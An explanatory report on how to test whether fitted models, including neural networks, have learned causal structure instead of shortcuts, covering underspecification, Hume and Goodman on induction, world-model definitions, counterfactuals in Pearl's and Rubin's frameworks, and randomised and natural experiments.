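# Testing whether a model has learned how the world works: counterfactuals, hypothesis tests and controlled experiments

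## Why can a model predict well and still be wrong about how the world works?

A fitted model makes predictions using adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set so that its outputs match collected data. Fitted models range from a straight line through points on a graph, which has two parameters, to large language models, which have billions. They forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions in plain English, and many are very accurate on cases like those in their data. People also want predictions for other cases, such as a warmer climate or a city after a road closure. In those cases, accuracy depends on whether the model reflects how the world produces the data or only patterns that held when the data were collected. The usual check on a model's accuracy often cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

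### Fitting a model and checking it

To fit a model, practitioners choose a family of rules, such as all straight lines, and a measure of error, such as the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. A computer then adjusts the parameters to make the error on the data as small as it can. A low error at this stage is weak evidence that the model will predict well, because a flexible enough rule can memorise its data, including the noise, and do badly on new data. Practitioners therefore split their data at random before fitting the model, fit it on one part, and measure its error on the other.

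Splitting the data at random makes the held-out test trustworthy but also limits it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a random split makes the training and held-out data samples from the same distribution. This training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which the model's data came. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats a good held-out score as a guarantee about average performance on future data from that distribution.

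A held-out score estimates a model's average error on cases from the training distribution. Changing the model's predictions for inputs that never occur in that distribution would not change this average, and changing them for rare inputs would hardly change it. A good held-out score therefore does not guarantee accurate extrapolation, meaning prediction for cases outside the training distribution.

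### A spring

Suppose a student stretches a spring from 0 to 10 cm and records the force every half-centimetre. The force in newtons always comes out at half the stretch in centimetres. Here are two models of the spring:

- the straight model: force = 0.5 × stretch, at every stretch;
- the levelling model: force = 0.5 × stretch up to 10 cm, and 5 newtons from there on.

The straight model and the levelling model both match all 21 readings exactly. If the student holds out five readings at random, both models predict those exactly too. The models make the same predictions between 0 and 10 cm, so even a thousand more readings in that range would not distinguish them. At 20 cm, the straight model predicts 10 newtons and the levelling model predicts 5, so a single reading there would be enough. At 10.2 cm, the predictions are 5.1 and 5.0 newtons, so a reading would distinguish the models only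 if the instrument could detect a difference of 0.1 newtons.

Both models are plausible, though most people would choose the straight one. The force from a metal spring is proportional to its stretch only up to an elastic limit. Beyond that limit, the metal yields and the force rises more slowly. Using the straight model at 20 cm assumes that the limit is beyond 20 cm, and justifying that assumption requires knowledge of the wire that the readings don't provide.

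D'Amour and colleagues give an example that, unlike the levelling model, has no bend placed exactly where the data stop. In a standard epidemic model, people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. One parameter, β, is the rate of transmission, and another, D, is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 a day. But an early case infects β × D others on average, which is 2 people with the first pair of values and 1.2 with the second. As a result, the model predicts that about 15 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5 per cent with the second.

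In a simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of parameter values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value for D. The model had the right form, because they had generated the data from the same equations they were fitting. They call this problem underspecification, meaning that many models do equally well on held-out data and the procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions outside the training distribution.

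The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank records to build 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye. The scores differed only in which variant represented each cluster of closely correlated variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out British participants. Their accuracy varied far more on participants the study classed as "non-British", and a score's rank in the British group was a poor guide to its rank in the other group (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

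### Structure and shortcuts

Structure here means the states and mechanisms that generate the data and still hold when conditions change. For the spring, the structure is its stretch and the elastic behaviour of the wire, including its elastic limit. A shortcut is a regularity that predicts well on the training distribution but is not part of the structure.

Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut learning" for a wide range of failures, which they illustrate with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could solve this task in at least three ways, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. Held-out pictures with the same layout can't show which rule it learned, because all three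 still give the right answer. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using position.

They also describe less artificial cases. An image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed to recognise them at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others.

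A shortcut may predict as well as the intended rule or better than it, and the difference matters when trying to remove the shortcut. In the star and moon pictures, a rule based on shape would have scored just as well as the rule based on position, so the data didn't favour either rule. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks. If so, a model that ignored the ink could score worse on held-out data, and choosing the model with the best held-out score would favour the shortcut.

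Current systems still have this problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four frontier models on questions from six widely used image benchmarks with the images removed, and on average the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy. This weakens the benchmarks as evidence of visual understanding. It is weaker evidence about what the models do when they have the image, because a model that can answer from the text may still use the picture. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical image questions, tests this more directly by changing one cue at a time. Thirteen configurations of open models averaged 62.63 per cent accuracy with all the inputs, 53.96 per cent with the text alone and 29.71 per cent with only the answer options. When the researchers reworded answers whose length gave them away, without changing the medical content or the correct option, accuracy fell by 6.58 points, so some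 of the original score had come from the length of the answers.

### Why more data of the same kind cannot settle it

Philosophers raised a form of this problem long before machine learning. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume asked why he should expect the next loaf of bread to nourish him just because earlier loaves had. Past experience, he wrote, informs us directly of "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time". To go further, we have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* calls the Uniformity Principle. Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can support this principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction and any argument from experience already assumes the principle is true.

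Hume's argument applies to the spring because the force could level off at 10 cm without contradiction. Other springs whose force stayed proportional to stretch out to 20 cm are evidence about this one only if it is like them. The argument also applies to the next reading at 5 cm, and therefore to the held-out check, which assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument can be answered. In practice everyone makes some such assumption, so it is useful to ask which one is being made and what other evidence supports it.

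In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman showed that "assume the future will be like the past" does not pick out a single prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* sets out his example. Suppose that every emerald examined before some time *t* was green. A thing is "grue" if someone examined it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody did and it is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* was therefore both green and grue. The next emerald, first examined after *t*, will be green if the pattern "all emeralds are green" continues, but blue if "all emeralds are grue" continues. The past observations fit both patterns equally well. The levelling model of the spring is like the grue pattern, with 10 cm in the place of *t*.

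Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date built into its definition, only because we take words like "green" as basic. If we instead start with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green), then "green" needs a date in its definition. His own solution was that we rightly prefer words like "green" because people have used them in many more past predictions, which he called entrenchment. This describes how people choose between words, but it is hard to see why their past choices would affect whether emeralds examined later turn out to be green.

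Goodman's problem also bears on the difference between structure and coincidence. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The generalisation that all copper conducts electricity supports the counterfactual that this piece of wood would conduct if it were copper. But if every man in a room happens to be a third son, it does not follow that another man would be one if he walked in, because the pattern is a coincidence.

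Machine learning has its own version of the problem in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Each morning for three days, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories. Whichever of the 128 possible strategies you follow, you get every guess right in one history, one wrong in three, two wrong in three, and all three wrong in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, your expected error rate is therefore one half under every strategy, including both "guess that tomorrow will be like today" and "guess the opposite".

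Under the No Free Lunch theorem for sorting cases into two classes, every learning algorithm has the same expected error, one half, on cases outside its training data. The theorem assumes that all possible problems are weighted equally, that error is measured only on unseen cases, and that all mistakes count alike. Critics have concentrated on the equal weights. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, past cases carry no information about new ones, so all learning methods perform equally well on them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never meant to advocate the equal weighting and uses it as a mathematical tool. He argues that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is relying on some assumption about which problems arise in the world. In his account, even choosing the model with the best held-out score has no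 formal justification without such an assumption.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert has not justified the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. They defend a weaker claim that does not need the equal weights: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This weaker claim is enough for the spring example, where a fitted model's prediction at 20 cm depends partly on the readings and partly on its inductive bias, the kinds of function the learning system tends to arrive at when more than one fits the data.

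Inductive bias can come from a network's design. The network that sorted stars from moons by position had a general-purpose design that connected every pixel to every unit in the next layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut. This kind of bias helps when it matches the structure of the problem, but we can't tell from a held-out score whether it does.

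### What "the model has learned the structure" can mean

Researchers often frame this question as whether a model has a world model, but they use the term in several ways. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) criticizes the use of the term for everything from next-observation predictors to the implicit knowledge in a large generative model, and distinguishes predictors, representations and causal models. In this report, a world model is a model's own representation of the states of its domain and how one state leads to another. A claim that a network has learned a world model, or has learned "the structure", can still mean three different things.

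Suppose a network learns from the logs of a spring scale. Each log lists the weights someone put on or took off the pan, and the reading after each change. The state of the scale is the total weight on the pan.

A network that has learned how the scale works should make the same predictions whenever the scale is in the same state, and different predictions when the states differ. For example, "add 3, add 2, remove 1" and "add 4" leave the same total on the scale, so the network should predict the same later readings after either log. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) measures both properties, because a network that always gave the same answer would pass the first test and fail the second. The paper reports that, in tests of this kind, a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately had not learned Newtonian mechanics.

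**Its internal activity encodes the states.** In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require that some simple function, often a linear one, can recover the state from the network's internal activity. Researchers look for this function by training a probe, a small predictor that takes the activity as its input. Li and colleagues add that the same simple function must not work on the raw input. If each log already listed the running total, finding that total inside the network would not be a discovery. They don't consider good behaviour sufficient, because a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game.

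**It predicts the effects of interventions correctly.** An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. If someone swaps the spring for one twice as stiff, the same weight stretches it half as far and the reading halves. All the logs came from one spring, so a network could track the total perfectly, and encode it in a form any probe would find, without learning anything about stiffness. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition.

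Each meaning needs its own test. Comparing predictions across logs that end in the same state tests behaviour, and the lookup table would pass. A probe tests encoding, but Vafa and colleagues point out that when a probe can recover several different descriptions of the state, we can't tell from it which one the network uses. Testing predictions about a stiffer spring requires either fitting one and taking a reading, or having good grounds for assuming how stiffness affects the reading. If one researcher concludes from a probe that a network has a world model and another concludes from a behavioural test that it doesn't, they can both be right, because they mean different things by the term.

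## What does a claim about data never collected mean, and when can data settle it?

We can test some claims about uncollected data by collecting the data. For example, we can check a prediction about a stiffer spring by fitting one and taking a reading. We can't do this for a claim such as "This patient would have recovered without the drug", because it is about one person on one occasion that has passed. Both kinds of claim have exact meanings in statistics, and we can use those meanings to work out which data would settle them.

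### Potential outcomes

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, states such claims using a framework he credits mainly to the statistician Donald Rubin. A unit *u*, such as a person, a plot of land or a piece of equipment, can receive either of two treatments, *t* or *c* (for "control"). It has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) under *t* and Y_c(u) under *c*. The causal effect of *t* on *u*, relative to *c*, is the difference Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

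Suppose a ten-year-old spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test. The child's score is Y_t(u). The score the same child would have had after a year of the standard programme is Y_c(u), which is never observed. We can't observe the effect because we can't observe both potential outcomes of the same unit. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume that a unit stays the same from one occasion to the next. If a room was dark until you flicked the switch, you assume it would have stayed dark if you hadn't, which is reasonable unless the light has been going on and off by itself. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. Some units get *t*, others get *c*, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average effect, provided the groups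 are comparable. Random assignment is the usual way to make them comparable. He stresses that both solutions rest on assumptions that are usually untestable.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Potential outcomes give names to the missing quantities without explaining how they arise. A structural causal model, a tool developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, adds the explanation. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, the model has four parts:

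- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables the model is about;
- a function for each of those variables, which gives its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Once the background variables have values, the functions determine everything else.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that determines X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model. It can differ from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x. Solving the altered model for a single unit gives that unit's potential outcome.

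Bareinboim and colleagues show how far apart the two distributions can be. In their example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. All the resistant patients who take a drug for it survive, and all the others who take it die. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to patients who have it. This selection makes the drug look effective in the records, where 74 per cent of the patients who take it survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. But if everyone were given the drug, only the resistant quarter would survive, whereas 40 per cent would survive if nobody took it.

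### What makes a counterfactual true?

In a structural causal model, the functions and the background variables determine whether each counterfactual is true. Philosophers have asked what determines this in the real world. For example, suppose a barometer falls before a storm because the air pressure has dropped. Would the storm still have come if the barometer had stayed high?

David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), answers such questions by comparing possible worlds. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. The closest worlds in which the barometer needle reads high are roughly those that match ours until just before the reading, when a small departure makes the needle stick. The pressure still drops in those worlds, so the storm still comes. It is difficult to say what counts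 as close, and Lewis later ranked the differences that matter, with large violations of natural law counting most.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward asks what would happen under an intervention on the barometer needle. The intervention must override the needle's usual causes, must not affect the storm except through the needle, and must not be correlated with the storm's other causes. Holding the needle in place with a finger would meet these conditions, and the storm would still come. Changing the air pressure over the whole region would not, because that could affect the storm directly.

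The two accounts agree about the barometer but have different aims. Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he couldn't rely on causal ideas when defining closeness. Woodward's definition of an intervention is already causal, and he doesn't try to reduce causation to anything else. The do-operator is closer to Woodward's account. His account also suits testing predictions better, because it describes an experiment that someone could at least in principle carry out.

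### Three levels of question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts questions into three levels.

**Association** concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, sales records alone can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

**Intervention** is about what would happen if we did something, such as doubling a price. Past sales at high prices may mislead, because whatever raised the price then may also have changed what customers wanted.

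**Counterfactual** questions ask what would have happened, given what did happen. One of Pearl's examples is whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him.

Under Pearl's rule, answering a question requires information from that question's level or a higher one. A held-out test on passively collected records therefore tests only association.

With a complete structural causal model, we can calculate a counterfactual in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose a pupil's mark is Y = 2X + U, where X is hours of tuition and U is the effect of everything else about the pupil. A pupil who had one hour of tuition scored 5. What would the pupil have scored with three hours?

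1. Abduction: use the evidence to find the background factor. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U is 3.
2. Action: replace whatever determined the hours of tuition with X = 3.
3. Prediction: calculate the mark with the same U, which gives Y = 2 × 3 + 3 = 9.

The corresponding question about an intervention has a different answer. If U averages zero across all pupils, giving everyone three hours of tuition would produce an average mark of 6. This pupil's mark of 9 is higher because the evidence shows that they score 3 points above average for a given amount of tuition. The procedure requires both a model of how the data arise and a way to recover U from the evidence, as Wu and Wang (2026) point out in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, but researchers often have neither.

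### The same observations, but different effects

Two worlds each have two variables, X and Y, that can be 0 or 1. In the first, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. In the second, a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y to the same value, and neither affects the other. In both worlds, half the records show X = Y = 0 and half show X = Y = 1.

Suppose someone sets X to 1 by hand. Y is then always 1 in the first world, but only half the time in the second, where it still follows the hidden coin. A fitted model that predicts "Y equals X" would make no errors on the records from either world, however many there were. Its predictions about the result of setting X would be right every time in the first world and half the time in the second. The hidden coin is a confounder, which is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome.

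Bareinboim and colleagues show that this construction works for any associated variables. There is always another model in which a hidden common cause produces exactly the same records and none of the variables affects any other.

The absence of an association is no safer, as another of their examples shows. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of patient:

- treated, and would recover either way;
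- treated, and would not recover either way;
- untreated, and would recover either way;
- untreated, and would recover only with treatment.

Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, because the treatment can help only the patients who didn't get it. It looks useless in the data because half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones.

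### The same trial, but different patients

An experiment would distinguish the worlds in both of those examples, but even a perfect experiment can't detect some differences between worlds. Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. The average effect is zero, but it doesn't follow that the treatment does nothing.

With two possible treatments and two possible outcomes, there are four kinds of patient. The table gives the share of each kind in two worlds that would both produce this trial result.

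| Kind of patient | With treatment | Without treatment | Share if it affects nobody | Share if it affects everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | recovers | does not recover | 0 | 1/2 |
| Harmed | does not recover | recovers | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers | 1/2 | 0 |
| Never recovers | does not recover | does not recover | 1/2 | 0 |

The shares of patients whom treatment helps (*h*), whom it harms (*k*), who always recover (*a*) and who never recover (*n*) add up to 1. The patients who recover with treatment are those it helps and those who always recover, so *h* + *a* = 1/2. The patients who recover without it are those it harms and those who always recover, so *k* + *a* = 1/2. Therefore *h* = *k*. Since *a* = 1/2 − *h* can't be negative, *h* can't be more than 1/2. The share helped could be anything from 0 to 1/2, with an equal share harmed. Enrolling more patients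 would give more precise recovery rates but would not narrow this range.

The same reasoning works for other results. If a share *p* recovers with treatment and a share *q* without it, the share helped is at least p − q (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and 1 − q. Wu and Wang give an example in which 60 per cent survive with treatment and 40 per cent without. The share saved could then be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. For instance, the treatment might save 20 per cent and harm nobody, or save 50 per cent and kill 30 per cent.

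Trial data can leave it completely uncertain what would have happened to an individual without the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues consider a patient who took the treatment and died in a trial with equal survival in both arms. That result is possible if the treatment affects nobody, in which case the patient would have died anyway, but also if it helps half of patients and harms the other half, in which case the patient would certainly have survived without it.

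The pupil's counterfactual mark of 9 depends on an assumption of the same kind. Suppose U is as likely to be any positive amount as the same negative amount, and the true rule is Y = 2X + U below two hours of tuition but Y = 2X − U at two hours or more. Under this rule, pupils who do well with little tuition do badly with a lot. An experiment that gave different pupils different amounts of tuition would produce the same spread of marks at each amount under this rule as under the original equation. But the pupil who scored 5 after one hour would have scored 6 − 3 = 3 after three hours, rather than 9. To get 9, we have to assume that pupils keep their rank as tuition changes, which may well be sensible but doesn't come from the experiment.

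### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their causal hierarchy theorem that these examples are typical. For almost every structural causal model, the three levels stay distinct, so even complete observational data cannot answer every question about interventions, and even complete experimental data cannot answer every counterfactual question.

"Almost every" means that if someone drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability of drawing one where the levels merge would be zero. Such models can still exist, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5, even though the probability of that is zero. There are exceptions for the step from intervention to counterfactual, but none for the step from observation to intervention. For example, if everyone recovers with treatment and nobody recovers without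 it, the formula for the share helped gives lower and upper limits of 1, so the treatment must have helped everyone.

The theorem concerns the space of all possible models, and the mechanisms people study may not be like random draws from that space. A light switch, for example, is close to an exception. The theorem also doesn't establish how much the data leave open. If 99 per cent of people recover with treatment and 1 per cent recover without it, the treatment helps between 98 and 99 per cent of them. The levels are distinct in that case, but few people would care about the remaining uncertainty.

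Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a second version using a notion of closeness between models instead of probability. They show that the cases where experiments settle every counterfactual form a "meager" set, a standard mathematical sense of negligible that doesn't require choosing a probability distribution.

Ibeling and Icard's version implies that no assumption strong enough to settle every counterfactual from experimental data can itself be verified, even by someone who could run every possible experiment. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, as the data grow, some series of tests becomes certain to accept it when it is true, while the chance of accepting it when it is false stays below a fixed limit. Such a hypothesis, if true of the actual distributions, must also be true of all sufficiently similar ones. "Everyone recovers with treatment"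 fails this condition, because after any number of recoveries the true rate might still be 99.9999 per cent. An assumption that settles every counterfactual holds only on a meager set, and meager sets fail the condition everywhere. Ibeling and Icard compare this result with the no-free-lunch theorems, which also show that data are not enough without assumptions.

Both theorems are about data without assumptions, so causal questions can still be answered when assumptions are added. Identification means showing that the data and the stated assumptions together determine the answer. In the example of the two coins, assuming that X and Y have no common cause and that Y does not affect X rules out the world with the hidden coin. It then follows from the records that setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1. In the trial with survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent, if we assume that the treatment harms nobody,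 it saves exactly 20 per cent. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) sets out assumptions under which every counterfactual question has a single answer.

Data can sometimes refute an assumption that they can't verify. For example, the assumption that a treatment harms no one would be false if fewer patients survived with the treatment than without it. But a trial that doesn't refute this assumption supports it only weakly, because a treatment that saved 50 per cent of patients and killed 30 per cent would also raise the survival rate. The support has to come mainly from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the treatment works.

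### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks claims about individual counterfactuals are best avoided. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check the assumptions made about them, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considers counterfactual arguments potentially misleading and unnecessary for working out the likely effects of a treatment.

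In the trial with equal recovery, for example, a doctor with a new patient needs two forecasts, one for each option, and both are 50 per cent whether the treatment affects nobody or everybody. Dawid endorses a principle he calls Jeffreys's Law, which says that models must lead to the same inferences if no observation can distinguish them. The two worlds in the table violate this principle, because every possible trial result is equally likely in both, but the reason a patient died differs between them.

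In *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference* (2000), a reply in the same journal, Pearl argues that ordinary scientific laws are counterfactual too. Ohm's law gives the voltage there would have been across a resistor at a different current, and nobody can pass two different currents through the same resistor at once. Physicists test the law anyway, by changing the current and measuring again. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all unobserved quantities. But the physicists are using Holland's first solution, which works because a resistor hardly changes between measurements, while a patient may change a good deal.

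Pearl's next example, about people, uses two questions that Dawid had contrasted: "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" and "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" The second is about an individual counterfactual. Pearl proposes testing it by following the same people through repeated headaches, assuming that their characteristics don't change.

Suppose half of all headaches clear up within an hour, with or without aspirin, and each person takes aspirin for one headache and nothing for the next. Suppose also that each person reacts in a fixed way. If aspirin affects nobody, everyone will have the same result both times. If it helps half of them and harms the other half, everyone will have opposite results. This test can therefore distinguish two cases that an ordinary trial can't. But if each headache clears up or persists by chance, about half the people will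 have opposite results, and those results don't show what would have happened to the first headache without aspirin. Treating several headaches in the same way would show whether a person's reactions are stable, which is why Pearl calls the assumption testable in principle, but nobody can be tested more than once when the outcome is death.

Pearl also argues that if a counterfactual conclusion has no practical consequences, a false assumption behind it does no harm. If it does have consequences, we can test it by whether the decisions based on it turn out well. This argument is convincing for decisions about future headaches but less so for blame. A court might award damages because a patient who died after a treatment would probably have lived without it, and no later event would show whether the court was right.

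Pearl also objects, more broadly, that Dawid's rule would restrict the ideas scientists may use as well as the conclusions they may draw. Negative numbers are useful even though nobody observes a negative quantity of anything, and Pearl thinks counterfactuals can be useful in the same way, as steps towards testable conclusions. He says researchers could have reached the main results of causal inference without counterfactuals but did not. That is a good reason to allow counterfactuals in the reasoning, but it doesn't justify conclusions about individual counterfactuals, the kind Dawid objected to.

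As the argument continued, Dawid developed a framework for causal inference based on decision theory. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) describes it as compatible in many respects with causal graphs, the diagrams that show which variables directly affect which. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) replies that Pearl has misunderstood his proposals. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls the approach that Pearl and others propose for choosing treatments for individual patients "dangerously misguided".

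Wu and Wang's survival rates are 60 per cent with the treatment and 40 per cent without it. If nothing known in advance distinguishes the patients the treatment would save from those it would kill, a patient who only wants the best chance of surviving should take it, whatever share it kills. But that share matters to someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. They need to know whether the treatment kills nobody or 30 per cent of patients, and they can't learn this from the trial.

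## How do experiments test such a claim, and what can stand in for them?

An experiment can estimate a drug's average effect across a group, though it can't show both potential outcomes for a single patient. When researchers can't run an experiment, they look for comparisons in existing data that closely resemble one.

### Why random assignment works

Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 1,000 patients and give the drug to those who get heads. These patients are a random sample of the 1,000, so their recovery rate estimates the rate all 1,000 would have had with the drug. The patients who get tails are also a random sample, so their recovery rate estimates the rate all 1,000 would have had without the drug, and therefore also the rate the treated patients would have had without it.

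This works because the coin toss is unrelated to anything about the patients. Apart from chance differences, the two groups have the same mix of ages, illnesses and characteristics that nobody measured or thought of. A doctor choosing who gets the drug would take some of the patients' characteristics into account.

### A drug that mostly goes to sicker patients

Here are invented records for 1,000 patients whose doctors chose the treatment. Half had a severe form of the disease, and the doctors gave the drug to most of those patients.

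| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

Both severe and mild patients recovered more often with the drug, but the overall recovery rate was 12 points lower among the patients who took it. The overall comparison is misleading because 80 per cent of the treated patients were severe cases, against 20 per cent of the untreated.

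Suppose for now that only severity affected both the doctors' choices and recovery. If the doctors had instead assigned treatment by coin flip, each group would have had about 250 severe and 250 mild patients. About 350 of the 500 treated patients (125 severe and 225 mild) would have recovered, or 70 per cent, compared with about 275 of the 500 untreated patients (75 severe and 200 mild), or 55 per cent. The trial would have shown that the drug raises the recovery rate by about 15 percentage points, give or take roughly 3 points for chance.

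Adjusting the doctors' records for severity gives the same answer. The drug raised recovery by 20 points among severe patients and 10 among mild ones. Each group makes up half the patients, so the average effect is 15 points.

But suppose doctors withheld the drug from the 100 frailest severe patients because they thought them too weak for it, and half of the 400 treated severe patients would have recovered without it. The records would look the same, and adjusting for severity would still give an effect of 20 points among severe patients, even though the drug did nothing for those who took it. Assigning the drug by coin flip would have divided the frail patients evenly between the two groups, whether or not anyone had recorded frailty.

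### What a trial assumes and what it leaves open

Trials also depend on assumptions, including that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. A vaccine trial can violate this assumption, because vaccinated people may be less likely to infect the unvaccinated, who then do better than they would have if nobody had been vaccinated.

Patients also have to take the treatment they were assigned. If some don't, comparing the groups as assigned still gives the effect of being offered the drug. Comparing patients who took it with those who didn't brings back the original problem, because the patients chose their own treatment.

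Finally, researchers need outcomes for nearly everyone. If patients who get worse on the drug drop out, the drug will look better than it is.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had trouble with participation and drop-out. Its earlier experiment had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In August 2025 it began another experiment, again deciding at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task. By then, many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they were withholding some tasks from the experiment for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

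If programmers hold back tasks before the random assignment to work with or without AI, the comparison of the remaining tasks is still fair, but these probably exclude the ones where AI helps most. If they leave tasks unfinished after the assignment, the comparison itself becomes less reliable, because the tasks finished with AI may differ from those finished without it. METR estimated that AI saved returning programmers 18 per cent of their time and new recruits 4 per cent, but both margins of error included no saving. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger.

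Even a perfect trial leaves several questions open. It measures an average effect, which usually isn't enough to determine whether the drug helped a particular patient. It also covers only the kinds of patient who took part. In the example, the effect would be 20 points in a trial with only severe patients and 10 in one with only mild patients. And a trial of one dose doesn't show what twice the dose would do, just as readings up to 10 cm don't show a spring's force at 20 cm.

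### Adjusting for what researchers have measured

Adjustment assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics, who gets the treatment is as good as random. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call this unconfoundedness. This assumption failed for the frail patients. Nobody can test it directly, because it concerns how treated people would have done without the treatment.

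Researchers can adjust for a single characteristic by comparing treated and untreated people at each level of it, as in the table. When there are dozens of characteristics, few people match on all of them, so researchers often use a propensity score, which is a person's estimated probability of getting the treatment given their measured characteristics. Matching treated and untreated people with similar scores produces two groups whose measured characteristics are similar on average.

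Adjustment also needs what Imbens and Xu call overlap, meaning that some untreated people resemble the treated ones. If every severe patient had taken the drug, any estimate of the drug's effect on them would be an extrapolation. Researchers can check overlap in the data, unlike unconfoundedness.

### Natural experiments

Some methods avoid having to measure every confounder by finding something close to a coin toss outside the laboratory.

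**Instrumental variables.** Suppose a clinic offers a drug to a random half of its patients, and 60 per cent of those offered it take it. Nobody else can get it. The recovery rate is 9 percentage points higher in the group that got the offer. If the offer made no difference to the recovery of people who declined it, the whole increase came from the 60 per cent who accepted, so the drug raised their recovery rate by 9 / 0.6 = 15 points.

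The offer is an instrumental variable. It changes who takes the drug, has no connection with the confounders, and affects the outcome only through the drug. This last condition is usually the hardest to defend. For example, an offer might prompt people who decline the drug to see a doctor about something else. If some people could get the drug without an offer, the method also assumes that the offer puts nobody off taking it. The estimate then applies only to people who take the drug because of the offer.

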